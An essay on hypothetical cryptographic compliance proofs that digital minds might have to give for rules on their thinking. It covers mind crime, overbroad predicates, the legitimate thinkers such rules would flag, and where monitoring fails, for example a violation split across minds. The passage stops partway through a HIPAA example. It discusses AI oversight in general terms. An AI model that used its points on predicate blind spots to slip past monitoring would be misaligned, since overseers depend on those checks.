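# Formal rules on thought for digital minds, and the legitimate thinking they would forbid

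## What is a formal rule on thought, and why would digital minds have to prove they keep it?

A formal rule on thought is a rule about thinking that a computer can check exactly, without a judge. Checking it requires a complete record of the thinking, which human brains don't produce but a mind running on a computer could. A digital mind here means a computation that has experiences. It might be an emulated human brain, copied in enough detail to run as software, or an AI system built in some other way. A digital person is a digital mind with the moral standing of a person.

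A future society might require digital minds to prove cryptographically that their thinking broke no rule, without having to reveal their thoughts. No such requirement exists today, so the evidence on how one would work comes from philosophy, the law on human thought and speech, psychology, and the software that now screens AI systems.

### Traces and predicates

A computation is a series of steps, each of which reads some values from memory and writes others. The complete record of these steps is its trace. A predicate is an exact test on a trace. It returns either 1 (flagged) or 0 (cleared), even in hard cases, and always returns the same result for the same trace. An authority would apply the predicate to one stretch of thinking at a time, called an episode.

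A toy version is small enough to run by hand. Suppose that each step of a mind's thinking writes a single word. The predicate T returns 1 if the words *person*, *cause* and *pain* all occur within some run of four consecutive steps, in any order, and returns 0 otherwise. Here are two traces to try it on:

- Trace A: door, person, cause, pain, silence, door
- Trace B: person, cause, door, silence, pain, person

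In Trace A, the first four steps contain all three words, so T returns 1. Trace B has three runs of four steps. The run starting at step 1 lacks *pain*, the run starting at step 2 lacks *person*, and the run starting at step 3 lacks *cause*, so T returns 0.

Suppose Trace A came from a mind that had built a simulated prisoner and was hurting him. T would then have flagged what its drafters meant it to flag. But the same six words could come from a historian reading an interrogation transcript, and Trace B could come from the torturer working in a different order. A real predicate would be far more elaborate than T and might test for patterns across billions of numbers, but it would still be a fixed function of the trace.

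### How a compliance proof works

A compliance proof is a cryptographic proof that the predicate returned 0 on a trace, and it does not reveal the trace. It would be a kind of zero-knowledge proof. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, observed that ordinary proofs reveal more than whether a proposition is true. For example, the obvious way to prove that a network has a round trip that visits every point once is to show the trip. They defined zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey nothing beyond the correctness of the proposition. In such a proof, as Vadhan (2007) explains in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, a prover convinces a verifier that an assertion is true, and the verifier learns nothing else.

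In a compliance proof, the digital mind is the prover and the authority is the verifier. The public statement is "I hold a trace that matches this fingerprint, and T returns 0 on it," and the trace is the secret input. The fingerprint, which cryptographers call a commitment, is a short string computed from the trace that hides its contents but ties the prover to them. Without it, a mind could think one thing and submit a proof about another. Something outside the proof, presumably the hardware, still has to confirm that the fingerprint came from the computation that actually ran.

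Such a proof needs three properties:

- Completeness: if T did return 0, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if T returned 1, no prover can convince the verifier, except by very unlikely luck. In the earlier conference version of their paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ for a statement n bits long.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier comes away with the truth of the statement and no other information.

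A colouring puzzle shows how all three can hold at once. The puzzle has a set of dots, some of them joined by lines, and each dot must be given one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The prover knows a solution. She swaps the three colours around at random, locks each dot's colour in its own box, and lets the verifier choose any one line and open the two boxes at its ends. Then she swaps the colours again and they repeat.

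A prover with a real solution passes every round. A prover without one has at least one bad line. If there are 100 lines, she fails each round with a probability of at least 1 in 100, so her chance of passing 2,000 rounds is below 1 in 500 million. In each round the verifier sees only two different colours picked at random, which he could have written down himself.

In software, encryption replaces the boxes. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement whose secret evidence a computer can check quickly has a zero-knowledge proof. "T returned 0 on this trace" is such a statement. So the cryptography hardly limits what a rule on thought could forbid, as long as someone can write the rule as an exact and reasonably fast test.

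Engineers have sketched something similar for present-day AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) turns a policy into an arithmetic circuit, a set of equations that hold only if the policy does, and the agent then proves that its intended action satisfies the circuit. In one example, the circuit compares the agent's clearance level with the classification of the data it is about to log, while the agent's internal state stays secret. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Aegis evaluation was a simulation, with proof times drawn from a statistical distribution, and presents a working system with measured times. Both papers deal with an agent's actions or data, whereas a rule on thought would have to cover all of a digital mind's thinking.

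That still takes a lot of computing time. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites about 120 seconds to prove one forward pass of a language model with 7 billion parameters. A forward pass produces one token, which is a word or part of one, so proving a thousand-token thought one token at a time would take about 33 hours. The paper's own scheme takes under a second because it proves only that the agent's output matches a re-run closely enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a researcher's view that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient to use on the training of large models. Proofs may well become faster, but their speed has no bearing on whether the rule is a good one.

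Even if the proofs were easy to produce, the verifier would learn only that the predicate returned 0, not that the thinking was harmless. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes proofs for auditing AI software that establish well-defined computational statements, which an auditor must then weigh as one input to a decision about compliance.

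Soundness also prevents the innocent historian who produced Trace A from making a compliance proof, because the statement is false for her trace. The torturer cannot make one either, so the authority cannot tell them apart unless the historian opens her trace.

Cryptography has at least one alternative. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, imagine an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to private hardware, report whether criminal activity is going on, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be open, so that everybody could check how it works. Such an inspector could use judgement, and might recognise that the historian's thinking is legitimate. But the inspected mind would have to let it in and trust it to forget, and a compliance proof would require neither.

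### Two reasons to look inside a mind

One reason a society might check a digital mind's thinking, rather than wait for its conduct, is mind crime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm done within a mind's own computations. Such harm need not affect how the mind behaves towards the outside world, so checking conduct alone could miss it. Yudkowsky's *Mindcrime* describes how it could happen without malice. Suppose an AI system has to predict how a man called Fred will behave. Better predictions need a more detailed model of Fred, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person may be a person, though not necessarily Fred. If the system tries out thousands of hypotheses in which Fred is miserable, it may create thousands of miserable people and end each of them when it drops the hypothesis. In another of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a subroutine with a mundane job, such as allocating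 memory, turns out to be reflective enough to be conscious.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively conclude that protective rules may have to cover an AI's private thought, because an AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them. They compare the task to child protection, and they would extend monitoring to privately owned computers. Such abuse may show few outward signs. For example, they would allow a contented digital actor to play a character in agony, but not if the actor's "method acting" produces an inner character who really suffers while the actor feels fine, and an audience could not tell the two performances apart.

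The other reason is the risk of new weapons. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to speed up innovation dramatically, including work that would make the means of global destruction widely available, and they think institutions able to regulate such work may have to be in place early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, and lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers. A digital mind that can do a laboratory's thinking in private could finish designing a weapon before anyone outside had a reason to investigate.

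The two cases differ in when the harm happens. A simulated prisoner who suffers has already suffered when the episode ends, and no later intervention can help him. This is harm inside the computation, because the thinking itself causes it. A weapon design that exists only as thought has hurt nobody. Somebody still has to get the materials, build the weapon and use it, and the authorities could step in at any of those points. This is harm outside the computation, because the thinking only prepares for it and a later action causes it.

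A rule against weapon design forbids a preparation for harm, unlike a rule against simulated torture, which forbids the harmful act itself. It therefore stops some minds that would never have gone further, such as one working out how to defend against the weapon. Such a rule may still be justified. If a mind can send a design in one message and an automated factory can build it overnight, the thinking may be the last stage at which anyone could intervene.

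A single episode can involve both harms, as when a designer tests a nerve agent on simulated people detailed enough to feel it. Bostrom and Shulman also raise the case of an AI that builds an accurate model of someone's inner thoughts from their public behaviour, and so perhaps violates their privacy merely by thinking. By the definition above, that violation would count as harm inside the computation, even though the victim is outside it.

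### When digital minds might arrive, and how many

Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. Their report, *Futures with Digital Minds*, is the fullest survey on the question. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that they will be created by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

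Caviola and Saad then asked how fast the population of digital minds would grow if the first one were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and of a trillion within ten. A minority expected much slower growth, in some cases over centuries. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already think digital minds are likely or important.

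A larger survey gives some check on that. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, a 25% chance that they would by 2034 and a 70% chance that they would by 2100. The 825 American adults in the same study gave similar answers. It is mildly reassuring that the numbers are close, though nobody has a track record of forecasting consciousness.

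Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% interval that spans several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they experience anything, so his figures are not a count of digital minds in the sense used here. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, are much more sceptical, arguing that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood.

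Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds, and in the United States some lawmakers are moving to rule out AI personhood. An Oklahoma bill would deny personhood to AI. The bill's sponsor thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). Similar measures have passed or are pending in several other states, and James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports another from September. The Oklahoma and Kentucky bills are largely meant to stop people and companies from shifting blame onto their software. But a rule against mind crime assumes that a being inside a computer can be a victim, and denying AI personhood goes against that assumption.

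### How a rule can fail, and what the dispute is about

The toy predicate T has already made two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is a legitimate episode that the predicate flags, as when T flags the historian. A false negative, or missed violation, is a real violation that the predicate clears, as when T clears the torturer's Trace B. How many errors of each kind occur across a society depends partly on the base rate, the share of all episodes that are real violations. If 3 in every 10,000 episodes involve real cruelty, the base rate is 0.03%.

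In law, a rule is overbroad to the extent that it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid. The term describes the rule itself, whereas "false positive" describes a single episode. T exists to prevent cruelty to simulated people, but it also covers reading about an interrogation, which involves no such cruelty.

Adjusting T trades one error for the other. Widening the window from four steps to five makes T flag Trace B, along with every historian, nurse or novelist whose thoughts include the three words at that spacing. If the window is narrowed to two steps, T never flags anyone, because three words don't fit into two steps.

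Those who favour a broad predicate can argue that a being created and hurt inside someone else's computation cannot leave or complain, and that nobody outside will notice. If the check on the trace misses it, there may be no other check, and on the faster forecasts there could be a great many such beings. But a narrower predicate would flag fewer minds that have done nothing wrong. Once flagged, such a mind can clear itself only by giving up the privacy that the proofs were supposed to protect. Bostrom and Shulman hold that freedom of thought needs adapting for AIs with superhuman capabilities in that area, which leaves open how much of it should survive.

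If the harm occurs inside the computation, supporters of narrow and broad rules are both defending digital minds. The beings a narrow rule fails to protect could be the same kind of mind as the thinkers a broad rule burdens, and could even run on the same machine. But a missed violation that causes harm outside the computation may endanger ordinary humans, who have never had their thoughts checked.

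## Which legitimate kinds of thinking would such a rule catch?

The toy predicate T flagged a historian because it could only match words. A better test would make fewer silly mistakes, but it would still have trouble with people who have good reason to think about terrible things in detail. Suppose that a legislature adopts a rule with these clauses, and that engineers manage to turn each of them into an exact test:

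- The weapons clause flags an episode in which a mind works out a complete procedure for making a weapon of mass killing.
- The cruelty clause flags an episode in which a mind represents, in detail, a person in severe pain and someone else who means to cause it.
- The ranking clause flags an episode in which a mind sorts ways of hurting people by how much they hurt, as a torturer might when choosing a method.

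Innocent people would do all of these things too. In each case, some fact would show that the thinking was legitimate. If that fact is in the flagged episode, a better predicate might test for it. If it is elsewhere in the trace, perhaps in a decision the mind made last week, the authority would have to check much more than one episode. If it is a fact about the outside world, no test on the trace alone can use it.

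### A historian reconstructing a weapon

A historian wants to know whether a wartime laboratory could have finished its nerve agent a year earlier. She has purchase orders, notebooks with missing pages, and two conflicting memoirs. For each gap in the records, she works out which procedures would explain the chemicals the laboratory bought and rules out those that would have failed. This leaves one sequence of steps that fits the evidence and would have worked. Someone trying to make the agent today could reach the same sequence by much the same reasoning, so the weapons clause flags them both.

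She is innocent because she wants to explain the past and will not build the weapon or help anyone else to. The flagged episode may contain only chemistry, since people absorbed in a problem don't keep reminding themselves why they are solving it. Her aim is probably recorded elsewhere in the trace, for example in the episode where she chose her subject or the one where she decided to leave the chemistry out of her book. But the trace can't show whether she will keep the procedure to herself, because it records only her thinking so far. It also can't show whether the procedure is already in every university library, in which case her work makes nobody more dangerous.

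The purpose of the weapons clause does give some reason to worry about her, even though she has done nothing wrong. If the procedure had been lost, she has now recovered it, and anyone who copies her memory will have it too.

### A novelist imagining a torturer and his victim

A novelist is writing a scene in which an interrogator tortures a prisoner. She imagines the room as the interrogator sees it and gives him reasons he would find convincing. Then she imagines the same minutes as the prisoner experiences them, asking what he notices and what he would say to make it stop. The first version is flat, so she tries nine more. The cruelty clause flags all ten because each contains a man in agony and another man who intends it.

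A drafter might try to exempt the novelist by making the rule check whose intention it is. The cruel intention belongs to the interrogator, who is fictional, and the novelist may despise him. *On the Ethics of Imagination and Ethical-Aesthetic Value Interaction in Fiction* makes a similar argument about finished books. It holds that the ethical value of a work of fiction comes only from attitudes we can attribute to actual agents.

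But if the cruelty clause exists to prevent suffering inside the computation, the novelist's attitude doesn't matter. If the prisoner is only a description, she has hurt nobody, and that would be true even if she had enjoyed imagining the scene. If she has imagined him in such detail that he has experiences (whether a character could ever be a person is a separate question), her literary purpose doesn't lessen his suffering. She is innocent because nobody in the episode is suffering at her hands. That is a fact about the flagged episode itself, so the record contains the evidence for it, provided that someone knows what to look for.

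Readers also lose something when the rule flags her. *In Defense of Evil Stories* argues that stories about evil can provoke a valuable kind of moral reflection, and that people are sometimes obligated to engage with them.

### An ethicist comparing kinds of suffering

An ethicist who wants to know whether an hour of agony is worse than ten years of dull pain imagines each in turn, changes one feature at a time, and asks which she would rather spare a stranger. She does the same for fear, humiliation and grief, and ends up with a list with the worst at the top. An interrogator looking for the most effective method could use the same list, so the ethicist's episode of thinking triggers the ranking clause.

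The ethicist's list is innocent because it is used to decide what suffering to relieve first. If she is advising a hospital that is short of painkillers, she may make that decision within the flagged episode, where a predicate could take account of it. If she makes it a month later, it is elsewhere in her trace. If she is doing pure theory, she may never make it, because she publishes the list and other people decide what to do with it. Her trace then doesn't contain the fact that makes the list innocent.

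A rule that tested for approval of a wrong, rather than for thoughts about it, would still catch some legitimate work in ethics. In *The Sheriff in Our Minds* (2022), the philosopher Samuel Director points out that someone writing a paper on why rape is wrong has to think about rape, and says that this is permissible because the writer doesn't endorse it. A test for approval would protect an ethicist who condemns what she is thinking about. But ethicists also build the best case they can for views they reject, which may look like approval. Occasionally an ethicist sincerely concludes that torture would be right in some extreme emergency. The test would flag her for following an argument to a conclusion that other ethicists are free to dispute.

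### Five shorter cases

| Who is thinking | What the episode contains | What would acquit them | Where that fact is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survivor of abuse | A detailed memory of the abuse | She is remembering it, and she was the victim | Partly in the episode, if recall looks different from invention; the abuse itself may predate the trace |
| A clinician | How a violent patient might attack his wife | She is assessing the risk in order to protect the wife | Mostly elsewhere in the trace, with the referral and her notes |
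| A judge | Who tortured the victim, how, and with what intent | She is trying the case | Her belief that she is a judge is in the trace; her appointment is not |
| A defender of a water supply | The attack most likely to succeed | He wants to prevent it | Usually later in the trace, when he starts on the repairs |
| Someone with an unwanted thought | A flash of pushing a stranger under a train | She didn't choose the thought, and it horrifies her | Usually in the episode or just after it |

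The abuse survivor may be the hardest of these to protect. Remembering abuse vividly can cause her agony, and because that suffering is real, even a perfect detector of suffering would flag the memory. She may also imagine revenge. The University of Cambridge, describing a study that followed teenagers to the start of adulthood, reports that harm by other people triggered thoughts of killing, whereas financial troubles or parents separating had no significant effect. A rule against violent thoughts would therefore be more likely to catch people whom others have hurt.

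Whether the rule catches the defender depends largely on where one episode ends and the next begins. He has to finish the plan of attack before he knows what to repair, so the defensive part of his thinking may fall in the next episode. An attacker also thinks about defences, to get around them.

### How common are such thoughts?

Unwanted thoughts are common. In 2014 Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues, in *Part 1—You can run but you can't hide*, reported on 777 university students at 15 sites in 13 countries, from Canada to Sierra Leone. The researchers asked whether the students had had at least one unwanted, intrusive thought in the previous three months, according to Lab Manager's *The Surprising Truth about Obsessive-Compulsive Thinking*, and 93.6% said they had. Radomsky said in Newsday's *Most people have unwanted thoughts, international study finds* that for most people it had happened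 more than once.

Far fewer than 93.6% would have triggered the cruelty clause. The most common intrusions were doubts, which no rule would forbid, and the least common were repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones. Overcoming's *The Unsettled Mind* gives a lower figure for the same study, over 80%, but that figure covers mildly distressing thoughts on topics including contamination and doubt as well as aggression and immoral sex, so it is also too high an estimate for the cruelty clause.

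People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts more often and find them more upsetting, but Radomsky told HuffPost (2014) that the thoughts seem indistinguishable from everyone else's. If he is right, a test of a thought's content could not tell a patient from anyone else, and neither of them has done anything wrong. However, Clark, Abramowitz and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Part 3. A question of perspective* that some researchers have challenged the idea that ordinary intrusions and clinical obsessions lie on one continuum.

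In two studies published in 1993, the psychologists Doug Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked 760 undergraduates about something closer to what a rule might forbid, the last time they had thought about killing someone. *Do Humans Have Evolved Homicide Mechanisms?* (2023) reports that Kenrick and Sheets asked whom the students had thought of killing, how they imagined doing it, how often they had such fantasies and what had provoked them. Among the students, 79% of men and 58% of women reported at least one homicidal fantasy. A summary from Iowa State University puts the figure for women as high as 66%, presumably because the two studies gave different results.

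Later research found much the same. Crabb's *The material culture of homicidal fantasies* reports that most of the undergraduates' fantasies followed a frustrating or threatening encounter, and most involved weapons such as guns, knives or clubs. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss studied 5,000 people, 375 of them murderers, according to UT Austin (2005). He found that 91% of men and 84% of women had had at least one vivid homicidal fantasy, according to the Dayton Daily News.

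These are lifetime figures, and the thoughts are much rarer in any given month. In the study that the University of Cambridge describes, 14% of men and 5.5% of women aged 20 had thought in the past month about killing someone they knew. But a rule that checks every episode of thought would flag a person for a single such thought.

Some of these thoughts may be a warning sign. The criminologist Matt DeLisi and his colleagues found that offenders who had homicidal thoughts were more likely to commit a variety of serious crimes, Iowa State University reports. But he studied only offenders, and he says that most people's homicidal thoughts are brief and arise from a dispute. The Cambridge researchers did not examine whether violent thoughts led to violence, according to Neuroscience News' *Young People Who Experience Bullying Are More Likely to Fantasize*.

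All these studies rely on people's own reports, which could undercount or overcount thoughts of killing. People forget passing thoughts and may be ashamed to mention the worst ones. But asking someone to describe the last time they thought about killing assumes that there was one, and a student may count a muttered "I could have killed him" even if they weren't thinking about killing. A trace would include every thought that the student forgot or hid. It would also show that many of these thoughts had little content, and a rule with a clause requiring detail would not catch the muttered remark. Most of the samples were also made up of students, who are young and not representative of people in general.

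The survey figures apply best to emulated human brains. A faithful emulation of someone who has intrusive thoughts should go on having them, because removing them would change the person. The rate might still change, since an emulated person may face fewer humiliations in traffic and more from the hardware's owner. The surveys are no guide to AI systems built in other ways, which might never have unwanted thoughts or might have them constantly. Even a system that had none could work as a historian or a novelist, and the cases above would then apply to it.

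### Is any thought wrong in itself?

Most people who have imagined killing someone would say they did nothing wrong, because they only imagined it. In *A Wild West of the Mind*, the philosopher George Sher (2021) defends a general version of this view, arguing that no belief, attitude or fantasy is morally forbidden, however vile, as long as the thinker doesn't act on it. He accepts that a thought can be irrational or reflect badly on the thinker's character, but denies that having it is morally wrong.

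Sher spends much of his book arguing against the view that some thoughts are morally off limits. A hateful thought may lead to a hateful act, but he thinks the risk is never high enough to make the thought itself impermissible, partly because the thinker still decides whether to act. He also finds no convincing argument for forbidding a thought in Kant's ethics or in theories of virtue.

Sher then argues that a ban would restrict thinking too much. Thoughts lead to other thoughts, often unpredictably. If you must not imagine shooting a colleague, you would also have to avoid dwelling on the wrongs he has done you, or recalling films in which people like him get shot. Sher compares the ban's spread to dye in water. You would have to screen even permitted thoughts, so you could follow none of them wholeheartedly.

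Sher's point about dye concerns morality, not law, but it applies directly to a digital mind that has to produce compliance proofs. Such a mind would have reason to avoid any line of thought that might end in a flagged episode. A little experimental evidence suggests that penalties can shape thinking in this way. *The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) describes a study by Eriksen and Kuethe in which people said whatever came to mind in response to 15 words, and received an electric shock after five of their answers. When they went through the list again without shocks, they gave the punished answers less often, and some of them didn't realise why. The experiment shows that people learned to avoid particular answers, but not that the avoidance spread to neighbouring thoughts, which Sher's argument depends on.

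Director replies that bans on actions also extend to other actions. If murder is wrong, then so is buying a gun when you know that you will probably use it to commit one, and nobody thinks this makes the ban on murder unworkable. Swenson (2023), in *Risky Thoughts*, agrees with Sher that constant vigilance would be a terrible burden, but denies that anyone has a duty to be so vigilant. He thinks freewheeling thought is worth having despite the risk of going wrong, just as freewheeling conversation is worth having even though someone might say something wrong. He would ask people not to deliberately take up a thought they know is excessively risky, to turn away when they notice one, and to review their habits of thought every few weeks or so, which a decent person could manage. A predicate with the clauses above is stricter, because it flags the episode even if the mind turned away at once.

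A stronger reply to Sher is that some fantasies are wrong in themselves. Director asks us to compare two men who treat everyone equally well, one of whom is secretly a committed Nazi. He judges the Nazi morally worse, and concludes that endorsing evil is wrong even if nobody finds out. But Sher already allows that thoughts reflect on character, so he can agree that the Nazi is a worse man. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the Nazi has done anything wrong.

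Director's other main example is harder for Sher to accommodate. Alastair's friends constantly fantasise about killing him in grotesque ways. He never finds out, but he wants his friends to think well of him, and Director argues that his life is going worse because they don't. If so, their private thoughts harm a real person. The argument works only if someone can be harmed without feeling it, which many philosophers accept but many people will doubt.

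Others look for the wrong in desire or pleasure. A post on OUPblog argues that fantasies reveal desires, that some desires are immoral, and that satisfying an immoral desire in fantasy may strengthen it. But *It's nice and wise to fantasize* points out that you can imagine punching an arrogant philosopher without wanting to do it. *The Ethics of Imagination and Fantasy* treats taking pleasure in undeserved suffering as the clearest open question. Coates (2023) argues more broadly, in *A Defense of Weak Moralism*, that valuing anything puts rational limits on what you can privately feel and believe about it.

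The critics object to endorsing cruelty, wanting it or enjoying it, so none of these replies supports a rule based only on what a thought is about. A historian, novelist or ethicist can think about cruelty without doing any of these things. Imagining terrible things is not a moral problem in itself, according to *The Ethics of Imagination*. Director excuses unwanted thoughts because the thinker has no control over them. McCarthy-Jones holds that nobody is to blame for having an intrusive thought, but distinguishes this from endorsing or encouraging it.

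### When the victim is inside the thought

Sher's case depends on the fact that the people human minds imagine don't feel anything. In an earlier essay, which Director quotes, Sher calls them "shadow people" and says that nobody can have a moral obligation to a shadow. He describes each person's mind as almost literally a world of its own.

In a digital mind this might no longer be true. Suppose the tenth version of the novelist's prisoner is detailed enough to have experiences. He feels the pain and is someone other than the novelist, so her thinking now has an actual victim, even though he exists inside her computation. Sher's claim covers only purely private thoughts, and this one is no longer private, since it is also happening to the prisoner. And she can't say she never acted on it, because thinking it was enough to hurt him.

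Director, who doubts that there are any shadow people, asks where they exist and whether they appear whenever he thinks of them. These questions have answers for the prisoner, who exists in a particular part of the computer's memory and appeared at a particular step of the trace.

It is also easier to accept that this kind of harm exists than to accept that Alastair is harmed. His friends' fantasies are about him, and if they harm him, he doesn't feel it. In Yudkowsky's example of the miserable Freds, the models suffer, and the real Fred may be perfectly happy. So a person can deny that unfelt harms exist and think that no fantasy is wrong in itself, but still object to mind crime, because it is wrong to torture someone to write a better chapter or make a better prediction.

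Sher's point still holds, because a rule against creating beings that suffer would make the novelist wary of harmless scenes too. But Swenson suggests that the burden of vigilance counts against a duty only when the risk is not very high, and a real chance of torturing someone is a very high risk. His advice to turn away from a bad thought on noticing it would come too late here to prevent the pain.

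Sher's argument still applies in full to weapon design, where the harm is outside the computation. Swenson would answer that some thoughts are too risky even so. He imagines a man who hides a gun in a restaurant, knowing there is an 80% chance that someone else will find it and commit murder. In a second version, the man himself is 80% likely to come back for the gun and kill someone. Swenson thinks hiding the gun is about equally wrong in both cases, even though in the second the man could still change his mind. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that will very probably build the nerve agent should not design it. The historian almost certainly won't build it, so Swenson's argument gives her no reason to stop, but the weapons clause flags her anyway.

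## Why does a rule exact enough to prove catch more than it was meant to?

The weapons clause flags the historian because it tests for a complete procedure for making the weapon, whereas people object to helping someone commit mass murder. Applying that moral norm means judging who is helping whom and how likely the murder is. The drafters couldn't write that judgement as a predicate, so they chose something a computer can look for. Such a procedure often, but not always, accompanies the wrong they had in mind.

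The predicate therefore produces both false positives and false negatives. It flags some legitimate episodes because they contain a complete procedure, and it misses some violations of the norm because they don't contain one, as when two conspirators each work out half of the procedure.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that rules in general tend to catch more than they were meant to, because they rest on generalisations. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour rests on the claim that driving faster is dangerous. It is over-inclusive because it also covers a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road. A minimum drinking age of 21 is under-inclusive to the extent that some people over 21 can't drink responsibly. The philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew uses both examples in her review of the book and explains that Schauer doesn't regard such rules as defective.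 A bad fit raises the question of whether to revise the rule, but people often keep applying it even when they can see that its justification fails in a particular case. Schauer calls such a generalisation entrenched, and without this persistence a rule would only be advice, since everyone would drop it whenever it led to a bad result.

### A truck in the park

In 1958 the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart used it to show that a rule has a core of clear applications, surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones (Schauer 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). A car falls in the core, while a child's toy car falls in the penumbra, where somebody has to decide whether the rule applies. Fuller replied with the example of a working army truck that some local people want to mount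 on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think the ban was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself.

Now suppose the park replaces its keeper with an automatic gate. The gate applies a predicate, V, which returns 1 for anything that has wheels and an engine and weighs more than 50 kilograms. The ban's purpose is to keep the park safe and quiet.

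V has no borderline cases, because its drafters settled them all when they chose the three conditions. The toy car meets those conditions and a motorcycle doesn't. Greenawalt, in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, asks whether a sensible view of how rules work commits anyone to a particular view of what they mean. V leaves little to interpret, because its meaning is the calculation it performs.

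But V doesn't solve Fuller's problem. It flags the memorial truck and an ambulance coming for a man who has collapsed by the pond, and it allows a bull and a brass band. A keeper who knew what the ban was for would have let the ambulance through and stopped the bull. The drafters of V had to make all their judgements before they knew about the truck. They can add an exception for memorials once they hear of it, but that won't help with the next case nobody foresaw.

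A compliance proof entrenches the rule completely. A judge who thinks a law gives an absurd result can sometimes find a way around it, but a digital mind whose trace returned 1 can't prove that it returned 0, even if the authority agrees that the result is absurd. This rigidity does help prevent favoritism, since a keeper who can admit an ambulance can also admit a relative's car. Digital minds who expected prejudice from human inspectors might well prefer a crude rule that treats everyone alike.

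The cases a rule misses can be just as hard to foresee as the ones it catches by mistake. Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich (2026), in *Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy*, wrote freedom of thought as a formal duty: nobody may make it impossible for Alice to accept, reject or suspend judgement on a protected belief. They imagined a platform called Cerebra that infers her beliefs from brain signals. The protected belief is that climate change is acceptable. Alice already thinks that this year is warmer than last, and that if last year was also too cold, climate change is acceptable. Cerebra steers her into believing that last year was too cold, and she draws the conclusion herself.

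Cerebra never forced the protected belief on Alice, so a checker that looks only for direct coercion would miss the harm. Pasetto and his colleagues used automated reasoning software to confirm that the scenario is consistent, meaning Cerebra can keep the formal duty and still harm Alice this way. The case is invented, but it shows how a violator can comply with a formal rule by acting on something closely related to what the rule protects.

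### What Rice's theorem rules out

A well-known mathematical limit on testing programs does not make every rule on thought unworkable. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. A semantic property concerns what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever outputs the recipe for a nerve agent, rather than how its code is written. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

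The proof assumes a perfect tester for whether a program will ever output the recipe. For any program P, we can build a program Q that runs P with its output suppressed and then prints the recipe. Q prints the recipe if and only if P finishes, so testing Q would tell us whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can tell this for every program, so the perfect tester can't exist.

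Rice's theorem is about the outputs a program gives for its inputs, whereas mind crime happens inside the computation. The same trick still works for the toy predicate T. We can write a program that runs P with enough harmless words between its steps that *person*, *cause* and *pain* never come within four steps of one another, then writes the three words in a row if P finishes. We could again use a perfect test for whether a program ever triggers T to find out whether P finishes.

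So no test can perfectly predict what every program will do. An imperfect test could still reject every program it can't prove safe, which would keep out all the unsafe programs and some harmless ones too.

Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out compliance proofs, because they are about finished traces, and a computer can test a finished trace. To apply T to a trace of a million steps, it checks 999,997 runs of four steps and then stops. The same is true of any computable predicate, meaning one that a computer can always evaluate on a finite trace, given enough time.

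The theorem matters more if a society wants to prevent mind crime instead of discovering it afterwards, because an authority would then have to approve each program before it runs. If the authority refuses to risk missing a violation, it needs the cautious tester, and some harmless minds will never get permission to run. To check for weapon design, it could run the program in isolation for a limited number of steps and inspect the output. It couldn't check for simulated torture this way, because the trial run would hurt the victim.

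Finished traces are hard to judge because nobody has an exact description of cruelty or pain as a pattern of numbers, and because the traces lack context, such as whether the historian's procedure is already in every university library. Whether she will ever build the weapon is a question about a program's future behavior, the kind Rice's theorem is about.

### When hospital privacy law was put into logic

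One attempt to translate a real law into exact tests gives some idea of how much gets lost. The privacy rule of HIPAA, the American Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, controls when hospitals and others may disclose information about patients. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that checks a hospital's records against the rule's 84 clauses on disclosure.

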